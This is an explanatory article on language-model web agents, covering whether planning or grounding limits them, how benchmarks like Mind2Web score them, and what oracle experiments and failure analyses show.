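# Planning and grounding as the bottleneck for language-model web agents

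## How does a web agent turn an instruction into a click?

A web agent is a language model and surrounding software that together carry out tasks in a web browser. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to book a flight or find a shop's opening hours, and the agent clicks, types and reads pages until it reaches the goal or stops. The software, called the scaffold, gives the model each new page, records what the agent has done and performs the actions the model chooses.

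A web agent has a planning problem when it chooses the wrong action, and a grounding problem when it chooses the right action but clicks on something else because it cannot find the right button on the page. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about which problem holds web agents back. A team that blames planning will look for a model that reasons better, while a team that blames grounding will work on how the agent reads a page.

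### One step of one task

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) explained their agent, SeeAct, using the task "Rent a truck with the lowest rate" on a truck rental website. SeeAct ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes in images as well as text.

The agent works in a loop. At step $t$ the model receives the task $T$, the current state of the page $s_t$ and the list of actions it has already taken, and it returns the next action:

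$$a_t = \pi(s_t, T, \{a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}\})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and its prompt. The scaffold performs $a_t$ in the browser, the website returns a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats.

The page can reach the model in several forms. The browser builds the DOM, a tree of elements such as buttons, links and fields, from the page's source code, or HTML. A scaffold can pass on the raw HTML, a cleaned-up list of DOM elements, or the accessibility tree, a reduced version of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. It can also take a screenshot. Each form loses something, such as the contents of images in HTML or, in a screenshot, the link to the code that the browser acts on. The forms also differ in length, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. For one page with 423 elements, Zheng and colleagues counted 186,490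 tokens for the HTML and 1,445 for the screenshot.

SeeAct decides what to do from the screenshot alone. Its prompt asks the model to identify the page, review the previous actions, check the image for what has already changed, and then describe a single next action. The prompt includes the check because the written history can miss changes. In one task, the website had filled in a drop-off date automatically. No earlier action recorded this, but the model identified it from the screenshot. On the truck page, where the next step is to start the search, the model describes moving the cursor over the "Find Your Truck" button and clicking.

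The agent must convert that sentence into a triplet $(e, o, v)$ that a browser can execute: the element to act on, the operation to perform, and any value the operation requires. Here $e$ is the button, $o$ is a click and $v$ is empty. For a date field, $o$ would be typing and $v$ would be the date. Simple text parsing extracts the operation and the value from the model's sentence reasonably well. Identifying $e$ is harder because it is one of hundreds of entries in the DOM.

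### Pointing at the right element

One solution is to let the model choose from a shortlist, as the agent MindAct does in *MIND2WEB* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023). A small language model scores every element on the page against the task and the earlier actions, and keeps the best 50. A large model then reads these as HTML snippets in groups of five, and picks one element or "none" from each group. It chooses again among the elements it picked, in new groups, until one is left or it has rejected them all.

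On new tasks from familiar websites, the multiple-choice format more than doubled element accuracy, the share of steps at which a model chose the same element as the recorded human. A fine-tuned model that picked from options reached 43.6%, while a model of the same type and size that had to write out the target itself reached 20.2%.

Another version of SeeAct uses no shortlist. The model states the element's type and exact text (a button, "Find Your Truck"), and a program searches the DOM for a match. This works well for the truck button but poorly for an icon with no text or a field whose label belongs to a neighbouring element.

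When the agent works from screenshots, the scaffold can draw a numbered box around each candidate element and have the model answer with a number. This technique, set-of-mark prompting, works well on pictures of objects and ordinary scenes. Zheng and colleagues found that on crowded webpages, GPT-4V often described the right element but gave the number of a neighboring box, or made up a number for an element that had no box.

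Numbering also works in plain text, where the scaffold lists the page's elements or available actions, each with an ID, and the model returns an ID. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared this with having the model write out the action and its target in full. The written-out actions were invalid 34% of the time, against 2% for IDs. But a valid action can still be the wrong one, and the model tended to pick an arbitrary ID when it was unsure, so some of the improvement may just be errors that have become harder to spot.

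The remaining option is for the model to output the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the screenshot, where the scaffold then clicks. This method doesn't use a list of elements, so no filter can remove the target, but the model needs training on images with positions marked in them.

### Why a crowded page makes this hard

Pages in the Mind2Web benchmark, which Deng and colleagues published along with MindAct, have 1,135 elements on average. Simple clean-up rules reduce that to 580, but they also remove the correct element about 5% of the time. MindAct then narrows the list to 50 elements, and the correct one was among them in 85% to 89% of cases across the three test sets. In the other 11% to 15%, the large model could not have chosen correctly, however good its judgment, because the correct element was not on its list.

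Leaving everything in has its own cost. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune4Web*, put the DOM of a typical modern page at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Scaffolds often cut such a page short, and even when it fits, the model's attention is spread thin. Their agent divides the work:

- A planner looks at the screenshot and writes a small instruction, such as finding the "Rate" button on a film's page and clicking it.
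- A filter turns that instruction into weighted keywords, and a short program uses them to score every element in the DOM.
- A grounder chooses from the 20 or so elements with the highest scores.

Accuracy at locating an already described element rose from 46.8% to 88.28% when the pruned list replaced the full one. An agent's grounding score evidently depends on how much of the page its designers remove beforehand, so very different scores in two studies need not reflect a difference between the models.

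On some pages, a text list isn't enough to tell elements apart. Zheng and colleagues describe a page with three "Schedule" buttons whose HTML is identical. The model tends to choose the first.

### Where planning ends

Researchers draw the line between planning and the rest in three different places.

Aghzal and colleagues define planning as breaking the task into an ordered list of subgoals, such as searching for trucks, comparing the rates and selecting the cheapest. They count everything needed to achieve a subgoal as execution, including choosing the next action, finding its target and noticing whether the page changed. They treat revising the list after a failure as a separate skill. Many agents never write such a list. *A Survey of WebAgents* (2025) distinguishes explicit planning, where the agent splits the task into sub-tasks, from implicit planning, where it goes straight from the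 instruction and the page to the next action. SeeAct's loop is implicit, so under Aghzal and colleagues' definition it has no plan to examine.

A broader definition counts choosing the next action as planning. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the sentence about the "Find Your Truck" button is a "textual plan", and grounding turns it into an element and an operation. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) also treats choosing the next action as planning. Its planning module takes the history, the page and the instruction, and returns a line of reasoning and an action, with any value to type. The framework has no grounding module, so finding the target is part of planning too.

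*From Grounding to Planning* (Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a group at IBM, gives the broadest definition of planning that still keeps grounding separate. It limits grounding to matching a name with an element, such as finding the right button on a page given the words "click Find Your Truck". Everything else is planning. SeeAct divides the work similarly, but its model writes its own description of the element, and the grounding stage has to resolve whatever that description leaves vague. The IBM group took the name from the recorded human action, so their grounding test starts from a description that is nearly always good enough, and vagueness counts as a planning error.

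The truck agent could make several kinds of mistake. It might never compare rates because its list of subgoals leaves that out. It might click "Find Your Truck" while the pick-up date is still empty. Or it might reach a page of results, correctly describe the button for the cheapest truck, the 10-foot one, but click the button for the 12-foot truck beside it.

| Mistake | Aghzal and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Shlomov and colleagues |
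|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves comparing rates out of its subgoals | planning | planning | planning |
| Starts the search with the date empty | execution | planning | planning |
| Describes the cheapest truck's button, clicks its neighbour | execution | grounding | grounding or planning |

The last cell needs explaining because the IBM group classifies a miss by the test in which it occurs. If a test gives the agent the name of the button and the agent misses it, the group counts the miss as a grounding error. In their planning test, the agent receives only the overall task and returns an element number directly, without a description that could show what it was aiming for. They limited that test to steps whose target their system had already found by name, which makes a pure locating error less likely but still possible. Any such error counts as bad planning.

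### The tests and how they score

Mind2Web is an offline test of 2,350 tasks that crowd workers recorded on 137 real websites. It scores an agent on saved copies of the pages, one step at a time, with the correct history supplied at every step. Besides element accuracy, it reports the step success rate, which is the share of steps where both the element and the operation are right, and the task success rate, which is the share of tasks where every step is right. On familiar websites, the version of MindAct with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right but completed only 5.2% of tasks.

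Offline scoring is also sometimes unfair, because the recorded human's route is rarely the only one that works. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, the human clicked "More" and then a link on the next page. GPT-4V found a direct link on the first page, which offline scoring counts as an error.

Mind2Web-Live, which Pan and colleagues introduced, moves 542 of these tasks to the live websites and keeps 104 for testing. It scores agents by key nodes, the points that any route to the goal must pass through, such as reaching a certain page or applying a certain filter. An agent completes a task when it passes through all of them.

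*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. A task is easy if a human needed up to five steps, medium for six to ten, and hard for eleven or more. Either people or a language-model judge called WebJudge decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge uses the task, the agent's actions and the most relevant screenshots. It agrees with people about 85% of the time, so small differences between its scores deserve little trust. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and WebJudge scores.

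Live websites change, so a task that worked last year may be impossible today. *WebArena* (2023) avoids this with 812 tasks on websites that researchers host themselves, including a shop, a copy of Reddit and a GitLab server. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes the wider set of actions available to agents there, including scrolling, switching tabs, going back a page and stopping with an answer. Evaluators score the result, regardless of how the agent reached it. *Surfer 2* (2025) lists three checks they can use alone or together: whether the agent ended at the right address, whether the final page contains a required item, and whether a language model accepts the answer.

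*OSWorld* (2024) tests agents on 369 computer tasks involving browsers, desktop programs and files. After each run, a script checks whether the agent completed the task. Only some of the tasks involve the web, but the rest pose the same problem of deciding what to do and then finding where to do it.

### Two papers, two culprits

In 2023 Deng and colleagues suspected that language models could break a task down well enough but had more trouble turning the parts into steps on a particular website. In January 2024 Zheng and colleagues, whose paper's title includes the condition "if Grounded", blamed grounding because their agent completed many more tasks when a person located the page elements for it.

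Shlomov and colleagues responded directly to that title in September of the same year. They argued that models of this kind could not act as web agents even with perfect grounding, because they too often chose the wrong element from a very short list. They predicted that a smarter model, more computation or flawless grounding would each have only a limited effect on real websites. The main gap, they thought, was probably external knowledge of how to turn an abstract request into the concrete steps a site requires. Both groups drew their tasks from Mind2Web, so different websites are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

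Later studies also disagree. Zhang and colleagues treat finding the relevant elements in a huge DOM as the fundamental challenge. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the dominant bottleneck, since their agents often failed even when given subgoals written by people. This may not contradict the IBM group's findings, because Aghzal and colleagues count choosing the next action as part of execution, while the IBM group calls it planning. If agents go wrong in making that choice, both groups could be right about the same failures.

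## How many tasks would an agent finish if its grounding were perfect?

Zheng and colleagues blamed grounding on the basis of an experiment in which a person did the grounding for the agent. GPT-4V described its next action in words as usual, and then either an automatic method or a human annotator identified the element it meant. Researchers call a stand-in that does one part of a job perfectly, or nearly so, an oracle. If an agent does much better with a grounding oracle, its own grounding was causing many of its failures, and any that remain must have another cause.

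### Single steps on saved pages

The team compared three automatic methods with the human on 30 tasks from each of Mind2Web's three test sets. The table gives the step success rates in percent.

| How the agent found the element it had described | New tasks, familiar websites | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the DOM for its type and text | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Numbered boxes on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
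| Choosing from a shortlist | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Human annotator | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Grounding by a person beat the shortlist, the best automatic method, by 20 to 32 percentage points. This gap is the main evidence that grounding limited SeeAct's performance. But even with a person doing it, 35% to 38% of steps failed. Some of these failures were probably reasonable actions that the human in the recording hadn't taken, and the rest were bad plans.

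The team also sampled 100 actions that GPT-4V had described correctly but grounded wrongly with the numbered boxes. In 54% of them, the target had no box, and GPT-4V made up a number when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46%, the target had a box, but GPT-4V gave the wrong number.

GPT-4V may not be entirely to blame for the made-up numbers. Only the 50 elements that a small ranking model had kept got boxes, so if a target had no box, the ranking model had already excluded it. Answering "NA" would have avoided a wrong click but wouldn't have completed the step. The sample also can't show how often planning fails, because the team chose only actions with correct descriptions.

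### Whole tasks on live websites

The team then ran SeeAct on live websites, using 90 tasks from the same three test sets. A person watched every run, closed pop-up advertisements, prevented logins and final submissions, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. SeeAct completed 37.8% of the tasks with the shortlist and 51.1% with a person doing the grounding.

The shortlist version completed 34 of the 90 tasks, and the version with perfect grounding completed 46. Perfect grounding therefore allowed the agent to complete 12 of the 56 tasks that the shortlist version failed, or about a fifth. The agent still failed the other 44, which is nearly half of all the tasks.

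Twelve is a net figure, since the human-grounded run may have failed a few tasks that the automatic run finished. It is also uncertain. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 28 percentage points. Both runs used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison should narrow that range. Even a 28-point difference would mean about 25 more finished tasks, less than half of the 56.

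The rescue rate was higher for single steps, where the person fixed between 35% and 48% of the shortlist's failures. One reason is that a task can contain several mistakes. If an agent clicks the wrong date on one page and fails to sort by price on the next, fixing the click doesn't save the task. So grounding was the only problem in the 12 rescued tasks, but grounding errors may also have occurred in many of the other 44. With a better planner, the same perfect grounding would probably have rescued more tasks.

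Changing the agent made a bigger difference than having a human do the grounding. MindAct with GPT-4, which read only text, completed 12 of the 90 tasks. SeeAct with GPT-4V and the shortlist completed 34, a gain of 22. This comparison doesn't isolate planning, because SeeAct also had screenshots and extra actions, such as pressing Enter. But it shows that in 2024 there was more to gain from changing the model and its inputs than from perfecting grounding.

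### Why the gap grew on longer tasks

The human's advantage over the shortlist was larger on tasks that needed more actions. Zheng and colleagues explained this by saying that grounding errors carry over into later steps. Simple arithmetic supports them. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and can never recover from a mistake, it finishes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

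At $p = 0.95$, the agent finishes 81% of four-step tasks and 54% of twelve-step tasks. At $p = 0.90$, it finishes 66% and 28%. A five-point difference per step therefore grows to 26 points over twelve steps. Planning errors compound in the same way, so a widening gap is weak evidence of which kind of error is more common. The group of longest tasks, with 10 to 18 actions each, also had only 18 tasks, so each one moved the score by more than five points.

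Some of the gap may come from the ranking model. On the saved pages, its list included the right element 85% to 89% of the time. At that rate, the list would include the right element at every one of ten steps only 20% to 31% of the time. The actual effect was surely smaller, because a live agent can often take another route, but the human annotator avoided the problem entirely by being able to choose any element on the page.

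The live runs differed in other ways too. In the human-grounded run, GPT-4V saw the part of the page on screen, could ask to scroll, and wrote its own summary of each action for the history. These differences could have helped or hurt its planning, so the 12 extra tasks don't measure the effect of grounding alone.

### Did the human also repair the plans?

Zheng and colleagues wanted an oracle that would identify the element, operation and value "as long as they are mentioned in the action description". A human annotator only approximates this. Suppose the model writes that it will click the search button, and the page has one search button for trucks and another for storage units. An annotator who knows that the user wants a truck will click the right one, probably without noticing that the description was incomplete. That choice is then counted as grounding, although the model never chose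 between the buttons.

Whoever carried out SeeAct's actions on the live sites almost certainly knew the task. If that person used this knowledge to fill in gaps, 51.1% overestimates the share of tasks SeeAct would finish with perfect grounding alone, and perfect grounding rescued fewer than 12 tasks.

A trained grounder allows a stricter test because it can be given an element's description without the task. In October 2024, a team that included several of SeeAct's developers released UGround, a model that takes a screenshot and a description of one element and returns the coordinates to click. The team trained it mainly on synthetic data, with 9 million examples from 773,000 webpage screenshots. The descriptions covered an element's appearance, position and function. In the full agent, which uses no HTML, GPT-4 or GPT-4o writes the description from the screenshot, and UGround returns the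 coordinates.

On ScreenSpot, which tests finding elements in screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites, UGround beat earlier grounders by about 20 percentage points on average. The lead grew to 29 points when a language model wrote the descriptions of the elements, as it would in an agent.

The agents that used UGround improved much less. On Mind2Web's saved pages, GPT-4 with UGround chose the right element 44.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for SeeAct's shortlist. On the 104 live tasks of Mind2Web-Live, GPT-4 with UGround completed 24, while an older agent that picked elements from HTML completed 22. With GPT-4o as planner, UGround's agent completed 20 and the older agent 23. These differences are too small to mean anything. Working from pixels alone was about as good as working from HTML, but it didn't help the agents finish many more tasks.

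UGround's developers examined failures by hand to find their causes. They sampled 60 from each part of ScreenSpot, Mind2Web and AndroidControl (a test on phone apps) and set aside those caused by mistakes in the test data. They called a failure a planning error if the planner had described the wrong element, and a grounding error if the description was right but the coordinates were wrong.

Most failures on every test were planning errors. Grounding accounted for only about 9% of the failures on Mind2Web. Most often, the planner clearly described the wrong element. It also described elements that didn't exist, or wrote descriptions so vague that human evaluators couldn't tell which element they referred to.

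Grounding caused a larger share of failures on ScreenSpot's desktop and phone screenshots, about 47% and 28% respectively. Many of these grounding failures involved app-specific icons, such as a stylized dollar sign for the payment service Zelle. A grounder can't tell what such an icon means from the image alone, so these errors come as much from missing knowledge as from inaccurate localization.

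These shares describe the failures that remain once an agent has a good grounder. They don't show that planning was also the larger problem for SeeAct, whose grounding was worse. *Agent S2* (2025) reports the same shift in a computer-use agent with specialized grounders, where planning failures had become the most common kind.

### Two estimates that don't fit together

UGround's results provide a rough check on SeeAct's human-oracle figures. With GPT-4o as planner, UGround's agent chose the right element on Mind2Web 46.8% of the time. If 9% of its failures were grounding errors, fixing them all would raise that to between 51% and 52%, but SeeAct reached 66% to 73% with a human grounder.

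The choice of tasks doesn't seem to explain the difference. SeeAct's human-grounded runs used only 30 tasks from each of the three test sets, but the shortlist method scored about the same on those tasks as on the full set in two cases, and only five points higher in the third. The planners and prompts differed, which may explain part of the gap.

Another likely cause is that the two studies treated vague descriptions differently. UGround's developers counted a description that nobody could follow as a planning error, while SeeAct's annotators had to decide what to do with it. This can't be the whole explanation, because vague descriptions weren't the most common planning error in UGround's sample. Still, if SeeAct's annotators did more than locate elements, its gap of 20 to 32 points per step overstates the effect of poor grounding.

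### How many grounding errors begin with the description?

A benchmark can also count planning errors as grounding errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, trained a family of grounders at Microsoft and tested one on 1,534 examples from ScreenSpot-Pro, a hard benchmark of professional desktop software where the target covers 0.07% of the screen on average. With the benchmark's short instructions, the grounder got 951 examples wrong, for an accuracy of 38%.

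The team then kept the grounder fixed and improved the descriptions, passing on only the examples that had failed so far.

| Description given to the grounder | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's short instruction | none | 951 |
| A longer description by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 292 | 659 |
| A description by o4-mini with the target marked, corrected by human experts | 236 | 423 |
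| Seven further attempts at the same kind of description | 88 | 335 |

In the first 292, the short instruction left some planning to the grounder. In one, the instruction contained the word "keyword", and the grounder clicked that label instead of the empty white box it belonged to. The grounder found the box once o4-mini described it as a white rectangle.

In the next 236 cases, o4-mini had described the target badly. For example, it located a button in the upper right corner of the window, where that button usually is, but two pages were open side by side and the button was in the middle.

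At face value, 528 of the 951 errors (56%) came from the description rather than the grounder's aim, but that share is probably too high. Every stage gave the grounder another try, and the last row shows that rewording an equally good description can fix some errors by itself. Some of the 292 and 236 may also have been fixed by chance. The corrected descriptions also came from a model that could see the answer, which no planner can do in real use.

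Longer descriptions also caused new errors. The grounder got 51.5% of examples right when it used o4-mini's longer description for every one, but it got 57% right with at least one of the short instruction and the longer description. So in about 5% of cases, the short instruction worked and the longer description didn't.

Of the 335 errors that no description fixed, 117 involved text in languages such as Chinese, which the grounder hadn't seen in training. Others involved very wide screens or targets that are hard to describe, such as the blank cell in row 13, column 8 of a table. Even the best planner would have trouble with some of these.

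Webpages are easier for a grounder than professional software. On the web part of ScreenSpot-V2, a corrected edition of ScreenSpot, the same Phi-Ground model was right 86.4% of the time with short instructions and 92.7% with descriptions from o4-mini. The better descriptions removed almost half the errors.

### Who is at fault when a description is vague?

The simplest rule is to ask what the agent was aiming at. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how screen-operating agents fail, counts a miss as a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning shows that it intended the correct target. If the agent intended something else, the study attributes the miss to poor reasoning or to misreading the screen. This rule works well when the reasoning is clear, but vague reasoning may not identify a definite target to compare with the correct one.

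The UGround paper used a more practical standard. A failure counts as a planning error if a person can't find the element from the planner's description, and as a grounding error if a person can find it but the grounder can't. For a fair test, the person shouldn't know the task, or they may again fill in gaps in the description.

People fail this test fairly often. In *MUG* (2022), one person described an element on a phone screen, usually in about four words, and another tried to select it. The second person selected the right element from the first instruction in about 79% of 77,820 examples and needed further instructions in the rest. The examples that took people more turns were also harder for grounding models. A short description that seems clear to its writer is evidently not always clear to a reader, though an agent's planner should do better because it usually writes more than four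 words.

Grounders also fail on descriptions that people would find easy. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three related models of modest size (7 billion parameters each). Models of this kind score above 85% on standard grounding tests, but they lost 27 to 56 percentage points when an instruction identified the target by its position relative to something else. A request for the button to the right of the search box is clear, so under UGround's standard those errors are the grounder's. The models also did worse when the browser was zoomed out to 70%, which planning can't explain.

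Even rewording an instruction slightly can cause a grounding error. *BiGrounder* (2026) describes a model that failed on some instructions but handled others with nearly the same meaning. It sometimes clicked "Activities" instead of the neighboring icon for Slack, a messaging app. Further training on varied instructions made the model more reliable. Poor training data may be one source of such errors, since *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) estimates that 23.3% of the instructions in openly available grounding datasets have quality problems.

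How failures divide between planning and grounding depends partly on how well the planner and grounder suit each other. A grounder may find a button when the planner names its text but miss it when the planner describes its position. Someone who looked only at the failed clicks would call that a grounding problem, although rewriting the planner's prompt could fix it.

Some developers put a third model between the planner and the grounder. In *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026), a refinement model uses the screenshot to rewrite the instruction before it reaches the grounder. It can add details about the target's appearance or position, which helps the grounder without changing what the agent is trying to do. But it can also turn "launch a new file explorer" into an instruction to click the "New Window" option. That rewrite chooses the next action, which Zheng and colleagues define as planning, yet any resulting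 improvement counts toward the system's grounding score.

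## Can a model pick the right element from a short list?

Shlomov and colleagues ran two separate tests, one in which they told the model which element to use and one in which they told it only the overall task. This kept vague descriptions from making the grounder look worse than it was, and helpful annotators from making the planner look better. When they published the study in October 2025 at ECAI, a European AI conference, they still concluded that planning was the main bottleneck and that existing techniques could handle grounding.

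### Finding an element by name

Mind2Web records which element a person used at each step, but it has no written instructions for single steps. The team created these instructions by joining the action type to the element's recorded name, as in "Click Submit". The agent then had to find that element on the saved page.

The WebNaviX agent first used rules to extract the buttons, links and fields from the DOM, along with nearby text that helped identify them. It ranked these elements by how closely their wording and meaning matched the instruction. GPT-4o then received the list and a screenshot with numbered boxes, and picked a number.

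WebNaviX found the right element in 703 of 777 steps, or 90.4%. The choice of model made little difference. Without the screenshot, GPT-4o scored 88.3% and Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, scored 87.1%. The way the agent read the page mattered more. GPT-4o scored only 78.4% with the prompt and simpler extraction rules of another agent, WebVoyager. Matching a name to an element seems to depend more on having a good list of elements than on reasoning.

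Some of the 74 failures were due to problems in the dataset, not mistakes by the agent. The instruction "Click on 5" could refer to five beds or the fifth of July. On another page, a search field and a search button occupied the same box, but only the field was recorded as correct. The team attributed about half of the failures to the dataset in one part of the paper, but 65% in another. If those steps counted as correct, accuracy would be 95% to 97%.

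### The steps that the grounding test left out

The team had started with a random sample of 1,000 steps and removed 223, nearly all because the page had another element that looked identical in the data. One page, for example, had a button and a link both labelled "Jobs". A name can't distinguish between two such elements, so removing these steps makes sense in a test of name matching. But a working agent would face this problem at about one step in five.

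Before drawing the sample, the team had also dropped 823 steps, about 11% of those that would otherwise have qualified, because its extraction rules had missed the target. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) instead gives a step zero if the list doesn't contain a correct element. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) leaves 372 such Mind2Web steps out of its main test but also reports a version that counts them as failures.

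The grounding score depends heavily on these choices. The last two rows below are worst cases calculated from the team's counts.

| Steps counted | Elements found |
|---|---|
| The 777 cleaned steps, with errors in the dataset forgiven | 95–97% |
| The 777 cleaned steps | 90.4% |
| All 1,000 sampled steps, with every removed step a failure | 70% |
| The same, with targets missed by the extraction rules also failures | about 62% |

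The lower figures are too pessimistic. An agent that guessed between two "Jobs" elements would be right half the time, and if both opened the same page, either choice would work. A planner could also write "the Jobs link in the top menu", but the team's instructions never included that kind of detail. Three identical "Schedule" buttons for different appointments are a more serious problem, because a wrong guess books the wrong time. The team didn't report how many of its duplicates were harmless.

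The test also made the task easier by giving the agent the site's own name for each target. A planner that writes its own description might call a button "search" when its label on the site is "Go".

### Choosing from the task alone

The planning test used only the 703 steps that WebNaviX had grounded correctly. The model received the overall task, the current page and the correct earlier actions. At best, it picked the recorded element 49.1% of the time.

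This contrast between the two tests is the main evidence that planning is the bottleneck. The agent could find all of these elements when it knew the name, but picked fewer than half when it had to work out what to do. The other agents did no better. MindAct scored 36.3% with GPT-4o and 46.8% with a smaller model that its developers had fine-tuned on Mind2Web.

Even so, some failures were not caused by the model's choice. WebNaviX chose from 30 elements, but its ranking method included the right element in a list of that length only 83% of the time, so the team reran the test with the right element always on the list.

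| Elements on the list | Accuracy with the agent's own ranking | Accuracy with the right element guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | not reported | 86.1% |
| 5 | not reported | 75.3% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 70.4% |
| 20 | 47.9% | 63.7% |
| 30 | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| 50 | 48.7% | 57.8% |
| All | 47.4% | 47.4% |

With a shortlist of 30 elements, guaranteeing that the right one was included raised accuracy by 13 points. So about a quarter of the failures in the headline result occurred because the shortlist left out the right element. Whether these failures count as planning errors is debatable.

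The other failures are harder to explain away. Even with only two options, the model was wrong 14% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Shlomov and colleagues considered this accuracy low for such an easy choice and cited it as a reason to doubt that perfect grounding would be enough.

The errors in the table must be concentrated in certain steps, or come mostly from a few wrong options that the model is especially likely to choose. If each wrong option had an independent 14% chance of causing an error, the model would choose correctly from 10 options only $0.86^9$, or 26%, of the time. It was right 70% of the time, and going from 10 options to 50 lowered its accuracy by only another 13 points.

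The paper implies that the team filled the list with the elements its ranking method rated highest. If so, the alternatives were probably hard to rule out, since they would be the elements most closely related to the task, and some may also have been good choices. *Why Generate a Click?* uses lists of up to 64 elements but fills them partly with random ones, which should make the choice easier. Accuracy on a short list is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else was on it.

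The team's appendix describes a flight booking form where a user can fill in "From" and "Destination" in either order. The recording contains only one order, and nothing in the task or the history shows which one. A model that had to choose between those two fields would be marked wrong half the time, however well it planned. If 28% of the steps had two equally good options, random picks between them would account for the entire 14% error rate. The real share is probably lower, but the team didn't measure it.

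The model was also slightly more accurate at the start and end of a task than in the middle. The team had expected it to do badly at the start, when there are often several ways to begin, and better towards the end. They attributed the dip to the complexity of the middle steps. Another possible reason is that people often fill in forms and set filters in the middle of a task, and the order often doesn't matter.

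### A prediction about smarter models

The team predicted from these results that a smarter model, more computation or perfect grounding would each help only a little. It thought that external knowledge was missing, and expected this knowledge to matter particularly in business software. A request such as "approve this expense" doesn't specify which menus to use in a particular company's system, and a model may not be able to work that out by reasoning alone.

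The experiment best supports the part about grounding. The agent could easily find these elements by name, so better name matching couldn't have fixed its wrong choices. The part about smarter models has much weaker support, because the team could test only the models of 2024, and its own results count against it. Using text alone, WebNaviX scored 35.1% with Llama 3 and 40.7% with GPT-4o. Adding screenshots raised GPT-4o's score to 47.4%. The better model and the screenshots together added 12 points, although the agent still failed more than half the steps. Agents built on much stronger models have since tested the prediction properly.

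To give the model more guidance, the team asked a language model to write a paragraph before each task explaining in general how to complete it, and then included that paragraph in the prompt at every step. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, or about 18 more correct steps out of 703, but the team said the improvement wasn't significant.

The result is weak evidence about the knowledge hypothesis, because the model wrote the paragraph from the task description alone and included no knowledge of the website. For a task about signing up for a virtual healthcare visit, it advised reading through the page to "look for any obvious links or buttons" related to appointments, which wouldn't help an agent that couldn't already find the right link. The prompt also prohibited suggesting a search bar, although searching is often a good way to complete a task. A fair test would have to give the agent facts about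 the site, such as which menu contains the appointment form.

### When a good action counts as a mistake

Offline scoring gives no credit for other good routes, and SeeAct's results show how much this can matter. Zheng and colleagues scored the same agents on live websites and on saved pages, replacing any of the 90 tasks that website changes had made impossible. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

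| Agent | Saved pages, every step must match | Saved pages, one mismatch allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct with a shortlist | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct with a person doing the grounding | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

With human grounding, SeeAct matched the recording at every step in only 12 tasks, but it completed 46 on live websites. About 63% of its steps matched the recording. By a rough calculation that accounts for the mix of short and long tasks, that rate would produce about 12% of tasks with no mismatch, close to the 13.3% in the table. By the same calculation, SeeAct would have needed to get about 89% of its steps right to complete 51% of tasks live without ever recovering from a mistake.

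Live agents recover from mistakes, so the true share of good steps was probably between 63% and 89%. In one case, GPT-4V noticed that a phone number was in the wrong format and planned to correct it. Corrections like this can't count in offline scoring, because the agent never sees the results of its own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the variety of workable plans, but their results don't separate the effect of that variety from the effect of recovery. The live version of SeeAct also had some extra actions.

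On saved pages, the fine-tuned model completed slightly more tasks than SeeAct with a shortlist, and twice as many when one mismatch was allowed. On live websites, SeeAct completed more than four times as many tasks as the fine-tuned model. A model trained on Mind2Web's recordings can learn which of several good actions the annotators tended to take, but this helps much less on a live website. In the planning test by Shlomov and colleagues, a fine-tuned model of the same type came within about two points of the best agent. The difference in their actual ability may therefore be much larger.

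*GUI-Libra* (2026) explains the problem with a simple example. Suppose that a page offers three actions: the recorded one $a^*$, another valid one $a'$, and a bad one. If $P(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, then

$$\text{offline score} = P(a^*), \qquad \text{chance of a valid action} = P(a^*) + P(a')$$

An agent that splits its choices evenly between the two valid actions scores 50% offline but never makes a mistake. An agent that takes the recorded action 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time would score higher offline but fail far more often in practice.

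Offline tests are more useful when they accept more than one answer. In AgentNetBench, the offline test in *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators listed several valid actions for each step, and the scores correlated strongly with results from live tests. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, records several people doing the same task and merges their routes into a graph. An agent passes if it follows any path to the end of the graph. Both methods are less likely to mark an agent wrong for a valid choice such as filling in "Destination" first, but they still reject good routes that no annotator thought of.

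### Scoring SeeAct one stage at a time

If many of the actions counted as planning errors in Mind2Web are in fact good, planning may not be the larger problem. Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* by scoring each stage of SeeAct separately. They ran a modified version with six models on 490 steps from 90 Mind2Web tasks.

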